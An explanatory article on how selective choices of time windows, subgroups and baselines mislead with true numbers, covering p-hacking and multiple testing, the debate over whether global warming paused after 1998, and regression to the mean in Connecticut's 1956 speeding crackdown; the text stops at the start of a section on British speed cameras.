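# Misleading with true numbers: selected time windows, subgroups and comparison baselines

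## How a true comparison can give a false impression

Cherry-picking is reporting the results that favour a conclusion and leaving out comparable results that do not. Every figure in a cherry-picked comparison can be correct, so a reader who checks the numbers against their source may find no errors. The practice is found in political speeches, drug companies' press releases, arguments about the climate and the charts that accompany new AI models. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether an analyst's search through the data changes the strength of the evidence.

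Any comparison involves a measure (sales, deaths, a test score), a period, a population, and a baseline, which is what the result is compared with, such as an earlier year, a rival method or a control group. Somebody chose each of these, often without giving a reason. Readers tend to assume that the choices are typical of the data, or at least that the author made them before knowing the result. When both assumptions are wrong, readers can form a false belief from a true number.

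### Six years of sales

Take an invented firm whose yearly sales run 100, 104, 120, 108, 112 and 116.

| Starting year | Sales in that year | Change to year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +16% |
| 2 | 104 | +12% |
| 3 | 120 | −3% |
| 4 | 108 | +7% |
| 5 | 112 | +4% |

Someone who wants to praise the firm can truthfully say that sales are up 16% from year 1, a critic that they are down 3% from year 3, and a sales director who arrived at the end of year 4 that they are up 7%.

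The bad news depends entirely on starting from year 3. The six annual figures allow fifteen comparisons of an earlier year with a later one. The three that start in year 3 show a fall, and the other twelve show a rise. Sales grew by 4 in years 2, 5 and 6, jumped by 16 in year 3 and dropped by 12 in year 4. If luck contributed to the jump, sales were likely to be lower the next year whatever the firm did (statisticians call this regression to the mean).

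Year 3 is a natural baseline for some questions. If the firm raised its prices at the end of that year and someone asks how sales have done since, a 3% fall is a reasonable if incomplete answer. The comparison misleads when a writer picks year 3 because of the answer it gives and readers take that answer to describe sales in general.

The other choices can be just as misleading. Comparing three-year averages instead of single years gives a 4% rise, from 108 in the first three years to 112 in the last three. Units sold can rise while revenue falls. Total sales can rise because the firm opened new shops, even if its old ones lost customers.

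### Lying, exploring and drifting

A critic who cherry-picks year 3 as the starting point can report accurate sales figures and still falsely suggest, without saying so, that year 3 is a fair place to start. This differs from claiming that sales have fallen every year since year 3, which is a lie that anyone with the six figures can expose, and from printing 106 for year 6, which is fabricating data. Cherry-picking can also be unintentional. A manager who remembers the good comparisons and forgets the others leaves out the same information as one who hides them.

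Exploration can involve the same calculations. An analyst might try all five starting years, notice that one gives a different result, tell readers so and look for the reason. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Auditing*, accepts such exploration if the analyst then tests the finding independently or defends it on separate grounds. She objects to analysts who present a pattern they went looking for as if it had been the question all along.

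A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting one because its p-value is low. A specification is a complete set of choices about outcome, sample, period, control variables and statistical model. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can run into the same problem even if they run only one test, if they would have run a different test on different data.

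One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 paper in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told their critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But the hypothesis was loose enough that a pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted it. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all the other days. In a paper on fertility and voting in the same journal that year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy reported an effect across all the women in their samples, whereas Durante and colleagues reported opposite effects in single and married women. A researcher who has seen only one dataset can think each of these choices was the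 only sensible one.

Strictly speaking, this is not cherry-picking, because the researchers have no unfavourable results to leave out. The p-value is still invalid, because its definition assumes that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like. The usual remedy is prespecification: fixing the question, the data and the method before seeing the results. Preregistration is prespecification on a public, dated record. When researchers insist that they would have made the same choices regardless of the data, Gelman and Loken ask why they did not preregister those choices.

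They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that other data would have led to another paper, but reports what these data showed. That researcher has to give up the p-value but can still offer the result as an observation. Readers then have to weigh it against how plausible the effect was to begin with.

### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose an analyst runs k independent tests at the 5% level and there is no effect anywhere. Each test has a 0.95 chance of finding nothing, so all k find nothing with probability 0.95^k, and the chance of at least one false hit is

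1 − 0.95^k.

If there are no real effects, the chance of getting at least one result significant at the 5% level is 23% with five independent tests, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty, passing one half at the fourteenth test. Mayo (1996), in *Hunting and Snooping*, takes the twenty-test case from the sociologist Hanan Selvin, who distinguished the computed level of significance (the 5% that the analyst reports) from the actual level (the 64% chance of finding at least one significant result to report). Luck is less likely to produce several significant results. With twenty tests, the chance of at least two is 26% and the chance of at least four is under 2%, so a reader who knows both the number of tests and the number of significant results can still learn something from them.

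Real tests usually share people or years, or measure outcomes that move together. False hits then tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. Twenty copies of one test have a 5% chance of a false hit, the same as a single test. Twenty tests made up of five different ones, each in four nearly identical versions, have about a 23% chance. If the test statistics are normally distributed with the same correlation between every pair, the chance of at least one false hit in twenty two-sided tests is about 42% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 15% at 0.9.

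So 64% is an overestimate for most searches, though not for all. If a false hit on one test rules out a false hit on the others, the individual chances add up, and twenty tests can make a false hit certain. The Bonferroni correction covers that worst case by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%, however the tests overlap.

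Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects easier to miss. *Auditing* retells an example from Benjamini and Hochberg, a heart-disease trial with fifteen tests, nine of which gave p-values under 0.05. Only three results pass the corrected threshold of 0.0033, and lower mortality, at 0.0095, is not one of them. Benjamini and Hochberg's own method is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false positives among all positive results. At a 5% limit, the mortality result passes.

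In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) argued against adjusting for the number of tests. He said that adjusting makes researchers miss more real effects, and that it treats chance as the first explanation for everything, which he said no empirical scientist believes. Mayo answers that nobody has to believe it. Researchers imagine a world with no effects only to work out how often a method would report an effect when none exists.

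### Does the search change the evidence?

In *Reasoning from Samples*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that an investigator must decide which characteristic to count before looking at the sample, a rule he called predesignation. As an example, he took five names from evenly spaced pages of a biographical index, four of them with usable dates. Three of the four people were born in a year ending in zero, and all four died on a day of the month divisible by three. Both statements are true of the sample but worthless as guides to eminent people in general. Had Peirce named these patterns in advance, their p-values would have been about 0.004 and 0.012. But he found them by looking for anything the four had in common, and a search that broad will always find something.

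Mayo develops this idea into a general theory of severe testing. She argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. When there is no real effect, a single planned test at the 5% level correctly finds no significant result 95% of the time, while a search through twenty independent tests finds none only 36% of the time. The analyst reports the same p-value either way, but the search was much less likely to expose a false claim.

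Mayo allows researchers to form some hypotheses after seeing the data. She defends the routine statistical practice of using one dataset both to fit a model and to check its assumptions. *Auditing* adds the example of police searching a DNA database for a match to a crime scene sample. They already know that a crime took place, so the search cannot mislead them about that, and false matches are rare. Each person they rule out strengthens the case against the one who matches. Mayo's criterion is whether the search made an error more likely, and here it did not.

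Likelihoodists reject the premise that an experimenter's intentions affect the evidence. They measure evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In *Evidence and scientific research*, Goodman and Royall (1988) used the logarithm of this ratio as the measure of evidence that they thought p-values lacked. This approach rests on the likelihood principle, which Lindsey (1997) quotes from Berger and Wolpert and which holds that all the information an experiment gives about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function for the data actually observed.

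A coin lands heads nine times in twelve tosses, and the last toss is a tail. The one-sided p-value against a fair coin is 0.073 if the experimenter planned to toss twelve times, but 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, although the tosses and the likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses about the coin are the same under both plans. Likelihoodists find this absurd. Many Bayesians agree, and they extend the point to selection. Senn (2008) quotes Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian's conclusion about a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity before or after seeing the data. Senn calls Dawid's analysis penetrating "but also rather disturbing".

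*BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) recounts an example that the likelihoodist Richard Royall accepted. Someone shuffles an ordinary deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. A trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would always produce that card, and a normal deck would produce it one time in 52, so the card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured a trick deck made up of that card just as strongly. Royall replied that people who find this troubling are confusing evidence with belief.

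The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose an observer starts with a 1% suspicion that the deck is a trick deck, spread evenly over the 52 possible kinds. Seeing the ace of diamonds multiplies the odds on one kind by 52 and rules out the other 51, so the overall suspicion stays at exactly 1%. The search does no harm here because the observer had already allowed for every trick deck the card might have suggested.

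This only works if somebody honestly writes down those prior beliefs before seeing the card. Mayo points out that hunting for a result works as well with likelihood ratios as with p-values. An analyst who searches twenty independent null effects for one significant at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding an alternative hypothesis under which the data are at least 6.8 times as probable as under no effect. The likelihoodist has to rely on prior plausibility to discount that result. Mayo wants the measure of evidence itself to include the discount, so that readers can see it.

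### What the reader gets to see

If all six sales figures are shown, the critic's motives hardly matter, because a reader can see the jump in year 3 and work out any other comparison in a few seconds. When there are many defensible analyses, researchers can run all of them and plot the results as a specification curve, which lets readers compare the results in much the same way.

Both of Mayo's texts discuss a real example, a study of infant training from around 1950. William Sewell and his colleagues looked for the links that Freudian theories of the time predicted between practices such as gradual weaning and later personality traits. They ran 460 significance tests and got 18 significant results, 11 of them in the predicted direction. Chance alone would give about 23. Sewell reported the full count and concluded that the study gave no grounds for rejecting the view that training made no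 difference. A likelihoodist could still say that the data on any one pair, such as late bladder training and nail biting, are the same evidence about that pair whether or not anyone ran the other 459 tests. Mayo would deny that the link had passed a serious test. The two sides do disagree, but if both can see the full table of results, they seem unlikely to reach very different views about weaning.

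If Sewell had published only the 11 significant findings that supported Freud, readers would have had no way of telling that they were due to chance.

Here the likelihoodist also has to take the search into account. Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug. Each trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it does not. One trial gives a significant result and the other four do not.

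A reader who sees only the success, and takes it at face value, will compute a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1 in favour of the drug. A reader who knows that the company ran five trials and would publish one success if it got any has to consider how probable such a publication was. The probability is nearly 100% if the drug works and 23% if it does not, so the ratio falls to about 4.4 to 1. A reader who sees all five results, one success and four failures, multiplies the original 16 by 0.20/0.95 for each failure and gets about 32 to 1 against the drug.

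None of these calculations uses a p-value or breaks the likelihood principle. The readers have different data, and for anyone who sees only what the company released, the company's rule for releasing results is part of the process that produced those data. Mandel and Rinott, in *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints*, illustrate the problem with drug companies that publish selected experiments. *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* (2014) makes the argument with two scientists, Alice and Bob. Alice has all her measurements and can ignore her own publication habits when she draws conclusions. Bob has only her papers. If she publishes her likelihood ratios only when they favour an effect, and Bob uses them without adjustment, he will end up believing in every effect she studies, whether or not it is real. To avoid this, he needs to know how often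 she gets false alarms and how often she misses real effects, although Alice needs neither number herself.

So the philosophical dispute is mostly about readers who can see all the data. When readers see only part of it, both sides need to know how the author chose that part, and usually only the author knows. A preregistered plan helps because it records, before anyone knows which will look good, how many trials, outcomes or starting years are under consideration. It doesn't guarantee that the planned comparison is fair. If the firm had announced at the start of year 3 that it would measure its growth from that year's sales, nobody could have accused it of cherry-picking, but it would still have reported a 3% fall for year 6.

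## The claim that global warming paused in 1998

In April 2006 the *Sunday Telegraph* published *There IS a problem with global warming... it stopped in 1998* (Carter, 2006), by Bob Carter, a paleoclimatologist at James Cook University in Australia. Carter cited the University of East Anglia's temperature record, in which global average temperature "did not increase" between 1998 and 2005. He added that it had decreased slightly, "though not at a rate that differs significantly from zero". Within two weeks the American press was repeating the claim (Media Matters, 2006). In 2007, 94 people signed an open letter in Canada's *National Post* stating that there had been "no net global warming since 1998". In 2009 Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, suggested that the world might not be warming, since average temperatures had been cooler over six years.

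RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists, replied that by Carter's criteria warming had also stopped in 1973, 1983 and 1990.

### An exceptionally warm starting year

El Niño is the warm phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific. Every few years the trade winds weaken, warm water spreads eastward, and the ocean releases heat that raises temperatures around the world. The 1997–98 event was one of the strongest on record. According to *Did global warming stop in 1998?*, a review by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, it contributed to the largest one-year jump in global temperature recorded until then. La Niñas, the cool phase of the cycle, outnumbered El Niños over the next 15 years, so a trend line drawn from 1998 starts unusually high and runs through a cool spell. Weak solar cycles and a series of moderate volcanic eruptions cooled the surface a little further. Meanwhile,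 the top 2,000 metres of the ocean kept gaining heat.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, gave the following trends in its 2013 Fifth Assessment Report.

| Period | Trend (°C per decade) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–2012 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| 1995–2009 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| 1996–2010 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
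| 1997–2011 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

The windows that start in 1996 and 1998 share 13 of their 15 years, yet the trend in the earlier one is almost three times as large. The IPCC warned that short trends are very sensitive to their start and end dates. Dennis Hartmann, one of the report's lead authors, said afterwards that a 15-year trend was not a very reliable measure of long-term warming, but that he and his colleagues felt they had to address the pause because it had become such a public issue.

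### From "not significant" to "stopped"

The IPCC's uncertainty interval for the 1998–2012 trend includes both zero and 0.12°C per decade, the average rate since 1951. The warming over those years was therefore not statistically significant, but the data were also compatible with warming at the long-term rate, so they could not establish that warming had stopped.

Short periods nearly always leave this much room. Suppose annual temperatures scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ, and each year's deviation is independent of the last. The standard error of the yearly trend over n years is then

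σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) puts σ at about 0.10 °C and the trend at 0.17 °C per decade for 1972–2000. Over eight years, the length of Carter's window, the standard error of the trend is 0.16 °C per decade, nearly as large as the trend. If warming had continued at the same rate, about one eight-year window in seven would have shown cooling, and a significance test would have missed the warming more than four times in five.

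Carter expected people to object that eight years were too few, and wrote that the same people would call the 28 years of warming from 1970 to 1998 dangerous. But the precision of a trend grows faster than the length of the record. By the formula above, a trend estimated from 28 years of data is more than six times as precise as one estimated from eight.

Whether the warming trend since 1998 is statistically significant also depends on the test. In *Debunking the climate hiatus*, Rajaratnam, Romano and colleagues (2015) tested the hypothesis that the trend in NASA's temperature record for 1998–2013 was zero. An ordinary regression gave a p-value of 0.10, and a regression that allowed each year's temperature to depend on the previous year's gave 0.075. Their most flexible method, which resamples runs of consecutive years and assumes no particular form of dependence, gave 0.019, or 0.005 when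 the period started in 1999. They trust this method most and see overwhelming evidence against a zero trend. That seems too strong, since sixteen annual values are not many to resample and the p-value varied considerably with the method. Still, because the same sixteen years can give a significant or non-significant result depending on the technique, a non-significant result is a poor reason to claim that warming has stopped.

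Rajaratnam and colleagues also examined the simpler claim that temperatures had stayed level since 1998, and the result depended on the baseline. The average for the following years was lower than the actual temperature of 1998 but higher than the temperature that the 1950–1997 trend line gives for that year. Some of the apparent fall is regression to the mean. Once they allowed for chance variation in a single year's temperature, the fall was no longer significant, while the rise above the trend-line value still was.

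### A start date chosen from the data

The claim that warming slowed down is harder to dismiss than the claim that it stopped. The IPCC's long baseline includes the 1950s and 1960s, when the world hardly warmed. From the early 1970s the rate was closer to 0.17 °C per decade, which is outside the uncertainty interval for the 1998–2012 rate. John Fyfe and colleagues argued in 2016 that any fair baseline had to start around 1972. They concluded that warming had been significantly slower in 2001–2014 than in 1972–2000.

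Their point about the baseline counts against Rajaratnam and colleagues, who compared 1998–2013 with 1950–1997, found no significant difference (p-values between 0.21 and 0.39), and claimed that their results clearly rejected a slowdown. Failing to detect a slowdown does not rule one out. Carter made the same kind of mistake when he took a failure to detect warming as evidence that it had stopped.

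Rahmstorf and colleagues accept the 1972 baseline but object to the significance test. In HadCRUT4, the temperature record compiled by the UK Met Office and the University of East Anglia, the trend dropped from 0.17 °C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03 °C per decade in 2001–2014. If the underlying trend had not changed, a randomly picked 14-year window would have had less than a 2% chance of a trend that low. But researchers had chosen 2001–2014 because its trend was low, and an ordinary significance test does not account for that.

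Rahmstorf and colleagues ran a simulation to account for the window having been selected from many possible ones. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature series for 1972–2014, each combining the steady trend from 1972–2000 with random noise that matched the scatter in those years. They then counted the series in which at least one 14-year window had a trend as low as the observed one. They did the same for 2000–2012, which some researchers had also proposed as a slowdown.

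| Record | Window | Earlier trend (°C per decade) | Trend in window (°C per decade) | Simulations with a window at least as slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 31% |
| NASA | 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 73% |
| HadCRUT4 | 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 65% |
| NASA | 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 96% |

If the 30 windows were independent and each had a 2% chance of a slowdown like the one in HadCRUT4 for 2001–2014, the chance of finding at least one would be about 45%. The simulation gives only 31%, partly because the windows overlap, but that is still far too high to call the slowdown significant. In NASA's record, a steadily warming world would almost always include a 13-year stretch as slow as 2000–2012. If anything, these percentages are too low, because the simulation fixes the length of the window, which researchers also chose after seeing the data.

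Many analyses also made the mistake of fitting one straight line up to the start of the supposed pause and a second, unconnected line after it. With a break at 1998, the second line starts well above the end of the first, so part of the warming falls in the gap between them, and the analyst reports that temperatures were flat afterward. Allowing a gap also gives the model more freedom to fit the data, which the test has to account for. When Rahmstorf and colleagues accounted for it with a break at 2001, the p-value was 0.064 in HadCRUT4 and 0.295 in NOAA's record, before any allowance for how people had chosen the date. When they required the two lines to meet, none of the five records they examined gave even 80% confidence that the trend had changed in 2001.

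Change-point analysis can deal with both the gap and the chosen date. The analyst fits a chain of connected straight lines to the whole record, placing the joints where they fit the data best. An extra joint always improves the fit a little, and improves it more when the analyst can put it anywhere. So a joint counts as a real change only if it improves the fit by more than the best-placed joint would be likely to by chance. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied this method to five records running up to 2016. They found changes in the 1910s, in the early 1940s and between about 1969 and 1975, and none after 1980.

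Carter had accused his opponents of ignoring the warming between 1918 and 1940 and the cooling from 1940 to 1965. The change-point analysis detects both episodes, at roughly the dates he gave, as well as the start of the modern warming. A fair complaint about the 28-year trend is that its starting date was also chosen by looking at the data. The analysis corrects for this and still detects a change around 1970, but none in 1998.

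### What researchers could have known

Scientists had published many papers on the pause by 2016. *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) found 224 peer-reviewed articles with "pause" or "hiatus" in the title or abstract, of which 90 gave both the dates of the pause and the temperature record used. In those 90, the starting year ranged from 1995 to 2004 and the length from about 10 to 20 years. The papers usually gave little or no statistical reason for the dates they chose. Early papers mostly meant that warming had stopped, while later ones often meant only that it was slower than usual.

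Risbey and colleagues tested windows covering that whole range, with and without a gap at the start. Temperature records change as their compilers find errors, so the team ran every test twice, once on the records as they stood in 2016 or 2017 and once on archived versions from the time. This tests the researchers involved more fairly than a reanalysis using only the better data would have.

Risbey and colleagues found no evidence of a pause under any definition in the later records. They found one exception in the archived records, which appeared in the old HadCRUT data when they allowed a gap between trend lines. Warming in a few windows of 13, 14 and 16 years was then so slow that fewer than 5% of simulated series contained a slower trend, though neighbouring windows looked ordinary. When they required the lines to meet, the trend from 1998 stayed above 0.1 °C per decade in every version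 of every record, whichever final year they used. They conclude that researchers using standard methods and the data available at the time had no good statistical grounds for announcing a pause.

Rahmstorf and Foster worked on both this paper and the 2017 one, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation. But separate groups have reached the same view of 1998. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, reviewed the earlier work and judged that the evidence for a slowdown around that year "lacked a sound statistical basis".

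### Was there anything to explain?

Fyfe and colleagues argued that the slowdown was real and caused largely by natural variability. They did not think that global warming had ended. Many of the 90 papers also assumed there was a pause and looked for its causes in the Pacific, the deep ocean or volcanic dust. NOAA also describes warming from 1998 to 2012 as slower than in the previous two or three decades. In climate model experiments, Pacific variability was enough to produce a slowdown of the right size and geographical pattern. Adding the observed volcanic eruptions and weak solar activity brought the simulated temperatures even closer to the real ones.

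These findings are compatible with the statistics. "Noise" means variation around the trend, and it has physical causes. Oceanographers can explain why one 15-year period was cooler than the trend would suggest even if a few such periods were bound to occur, and Risbey and colleagues acknowledge that research on the pause improved understanding of how the climate behaves over decades. The simulations are evidence against the further claim that warming in the early 2000s was *significantly* slower, which would suggest that something unusual had happened to the climate.

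A 2017 review by Iselin Medhaug and colleagues concluded that whether there was a pause depended on the period, the data and the hypothesis under test. Risbey and colleagues reply that this treats good and bad analyses as equally valid. They seem right about the statistics, although in most records the surface did warm more slowly in 1998–2012 than in the 1980s and 1990s.

A separate dispute concerned the measurements. Ships tend to record slightly higher sea temperatures than buoys, so the gradual switch from ships to buoys made the record show false cooling. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA corrected for this and reported no slowdown, even between the dates the IPCC had used. Their result depends on this correction, but the objection to a hand-picked start date applies to any version of the data. Rajaratnam and colleagues also rejected a zero trend in NOAA's uncorrected record,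 and Risbey and colleagues found little support for a pause in archived versions of the temperature records.

Problems with the data probably did help the idea spread. HadCRUT covered only 82% to 85% of the globe and missed much of the Arctic, which was warming faster than anywhere else. A new version in 2012 raised the trend since 1998 by about 0.05 °C per decade, which is as large as the entire trend in the IPCC's table.

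### Has warming accelerated?

After record temperatures in 2014, 2015 and 2016, some people began to claim that warming had sped up. Rahmstorf and his co-authors rejected this claim on the same grounds as the pause. In a 2017 Potsdam Institute statement, Rahmstorf said that global warming was "not slowing down or speeding up". The years 2023 and 2024 were hotter still.

Beaulieu and colleagues ran change-point analyses on four temperature records up to 2023. They found a change in the warming rate in the 1960s or early 1970s and none since. In HadCRUT, the largest difference in trends after 1970 came from splitting the data at the end of 2012. The warming rate was 0.19 °C per decade before the split and 0.29 after it, an increase of about 50%. Because they had found the date by searching, and temperatures vary so much from year to year, the later rate would have had to reach 0.39 °C per decade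 to be statistically significant. A smaller increase would have been enough if they had chosen 2012 beforehand based on satellite data or climate models. They also decided against a one-sided test, which checks only for faster warming and detects it more easily, because the idea of looking for faster warming came from the same data.

They did not conclude that the rate of warming had stayed the same. They calculated that a 35% change in the trend around 2010 would become detectable only in about 2035, whether it was a slowdown or an acceleration. The lack of a change point around 1998 therefore does not rule out a modest slowdown either.

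In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf got a different result in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* by removing some of the noise. They estimated the size and delay of the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar activity on global temperature since 1950, then subtracted those effects from five temperature records. On the unadjusted data up to 2024, their tests still fell short of 95% confidence. On the adjusted data, a change-point analysis found faster warming starting in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in every record. That figure accounts for the date having been chosen to fit the data. Fitting a smooth curve instead of connected lines gave over 98% confidence.

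Researchers could tune an adjustment like this to get the answer they want. But Foster and Rahmstorf published a very similar method in 2011, long before the recent heat, and at that time a straight line fitted the adjusted temperatures from 1979 to 2010 very well. The method also treats the two claims alike. It lowers the El Niño peaks of 1998 and 2024, which removes both the high starting point that the pause depended on and some of the recent heat that might have suggested an acceleration, but the acceleration is still there after the adjustment.

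The result is less secure than the confidence levels suggest. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment. If Foster and Rahmstorf removed too little of the 2023–24 El Niño, which they admit is possible, some of the acceleration could be leftover natural variation. Without 2023 and 2024, the change still reaches 95% confidence in the NASA and NOAA records but not in the other three. The five records are also not fully independent, since several of them share sea-surface data.

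Estimates of the new rate vary more than the evidence for a change would suggest. The change-point model gives 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the record, and the smooth curve gives 0.25 to 0.29. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the change-point figures, which agree better with trends over moving ten-year windows. But a rate measured from the date that gives the sharpest break is likely to be somewhat too high, and other researchers have published lower rates. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports two estimates of 0.27 °C per decade, one for the years after 2010 and one for 2015–2024. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who worked on the second, told Tandon that removing the effect of El Niño was "more of an art than a science" and doubted that the rate of human-caused warming had reached 0.35 °C per decade.

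Other reactions were mixed. Claudie Beaulieu, the lead author of the 2024 paper, found it reassuring that the signal appeared in all five records but warned that the acceleration might be temporary. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds preferred to speak of unprecedented rates of warming, because different periods and methods of removing variability can give very different answers. The climatologist Michael Mann saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years and attributed the recent spikes to El Niño.

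Unlike the pause, the acceleration has support from outside the temperature record. Sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming caused by greenhouse gases, and their concentration has fallen as the air has become cleaner. According to research that Foster and Rahmstorf cite, the combined heating effect of human activity grew about 50% faster in 2010–2019 than in the decade before. In simulations that Lenssen examined, average warming rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although the results of individual runs overlapped considerably between the two periods. These are physical reasons to expect faster warming about now, but they do not show that it began in 2013, so the statistical analysis must still allow for an unknown start date.

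The argument of 2006 could easily return, because anyone who starts from 2024 can truthfully say that the world has cooled. That year was the warmest on record, and El Niño had again pushed up temperatures. *Global warming has accelerated* (Tamino, 2026), a post on Foster's blog under his pen name, ranks 2025 as the third-warmest year in most datasets and the second-warmest in NASA's.

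## Connecticut's 1956 speeding crackdown and comparisons that start at an extreme year

In 1955, 324 people died in traffic accidents in Connecticut, the state's worst total of the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days for a first offence, 60 days for a second and indefinitely for a third. Judges depended on him for reappointment, and he threatened to replace the lenient ones. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 a year earlier. Deaths for the whole year fell to 284. Ribicoff said the programme had saved 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

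The psychologist Donald Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross re-examined this claim in their 1968 paper *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*. They point out that the fall of 40 deaths was less than half the rise the year before, which means that fewer than 244 people died in 1954. A critic of the governor could have said, just as truthfully, that deaths rose by at least 16% in two years despite the crackdown.

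### The formula for regression to the mean

Suppose yearly deaths vary around a steady mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between one year's deaths and the next year's is r. After a year with x deaths, a forecaster might expect some fraction b of the deviation from the mean to carry over, which gives a forecast of μ + b(x − μ). The average squared error of that forecast is

σ²(1 − 2br + b²),

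which is smallest when b = r. So the best forecast of this kind is

expected next value = μ + r(x − μ).

For normally distributed data this is exactly the expected value. The formula assumes both years have the same variance. If they don't, r has to be multiplied by the second year's standard deviation divided by the first's.

Suppose a state averages 250 traffic deaths a year, and the correlation between one year's deaths and the next year's is 0.4. After a year with 300 deaths, the expected number for the next year is 250 + 0.4 × 50 = 270. That is a 10% fall without any policy, so a governor who had just introduced a useless one could expect to report 30 lives saved. After a year with 200 deaths, the expected number is 230, a 15% rise.

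A record year for deaths usually combines lasting causes, such as bad roads, with bad luck. The next year's luck will on average be neither good nor bad, so deaths tend to fall even though nothing pulls them back to normal. If the series has a trend, values regress towards the trend line instead of a fixed mean. Global temperatures did this after 1998, an unusually warm year within a rising trend.

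### How a bad year chooses itself

Ribicoff compared the first year of his policy with the last year before it, as almost anyone would. But the high death toll of 1955 probably caused the crackdown, so the baseline was likely to be unusually bad even if he didn't choose it to make the policy look good. Campbell and Ross add that a state with an exceptionally high toll was more likely than other states to try something so drastic. They contrast this with studies of tornadoes and earthquakes, where the earlier figures cannot have caused the event.

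The choice of December made the comparison more misleading. Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* uses monthly figures, in which December 1955 has the highest death rate per mile driven of any month from 1951 to 1955. Deaths tend to fall after December anyway, and did so in six of the eight winters in the data.

To avoid this bias, Ribicoff would have had to start the crackdown at a time that did not depend on recent deaths, or use more years of data. Preregistering the comparison with 1955 would not have removed it.

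State officials changed baselines once the numbers disappointed them. By early September 1956, 194 people had died, compared with 195 in the same part of 1955. The officials then pointed out that deaths had risen 7% nationally, and that people in Connecticut had driven 100 million more miles with no increase in deaths. These comparisons are reasonable, and arguably better than the original one, but the officials turned to them only when the original one stopped showing much improvement. Campbell observed in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that administrators have more control over what gets said about their programmes when truly comparable baselines are lacking.

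### Nine years and five states

Campbell and Ross extended the comparison to 1951–1959. The fall in 1956 was the largest of the period, but only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958, and smaller than the rises in 1953 and 1955. On this evidence, the 1956 fall could easily have been ordinary variation. But deaths, which had risen in some earlier years, did not rise in any year after the crackdown.

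They then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell more than Connecticut's, even though Rhode Island had no crackdown. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed steadily while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut's rate and the other four states' combined rate widened each year. Regression to the mean can explain a drop right after a record year, but it doesn't explain why the gap kept growing for three more years.

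After removing the seasonal pattern, Glass tested whether death rates changed suddenly in January 1956. Connecticut's rate dropped by 0.15 deaths per 100 million miles, less than its standard error of 0.18. The average rate in the other states rose by 0.26, which accounted for most of the 0.41 difference. The one-sided p-value was 0.065, and it was as low as 0.030 under other plausible assumptions about how long random shocks last. Glass considered this reliable evidence of a drop, but he had not corrected for regression to the mean and said it was unclear how to do so. A lower p-value would not have ruled out regression, which can also produce statistically significant falls.

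Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had kept falling, but found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the cause. The best evidence for Ribicoff's policy came from 1957 to 1959, after he had declared it a success.

### Where Britain put its speed cameras

Britain's national speed camera programme created the same problem at thousands of sites. A stretch of road qualified for a camera only if a minimum number of collisions and serious casualties had occurred there in recent years. Evaluators then often used much the same years as the baseline.

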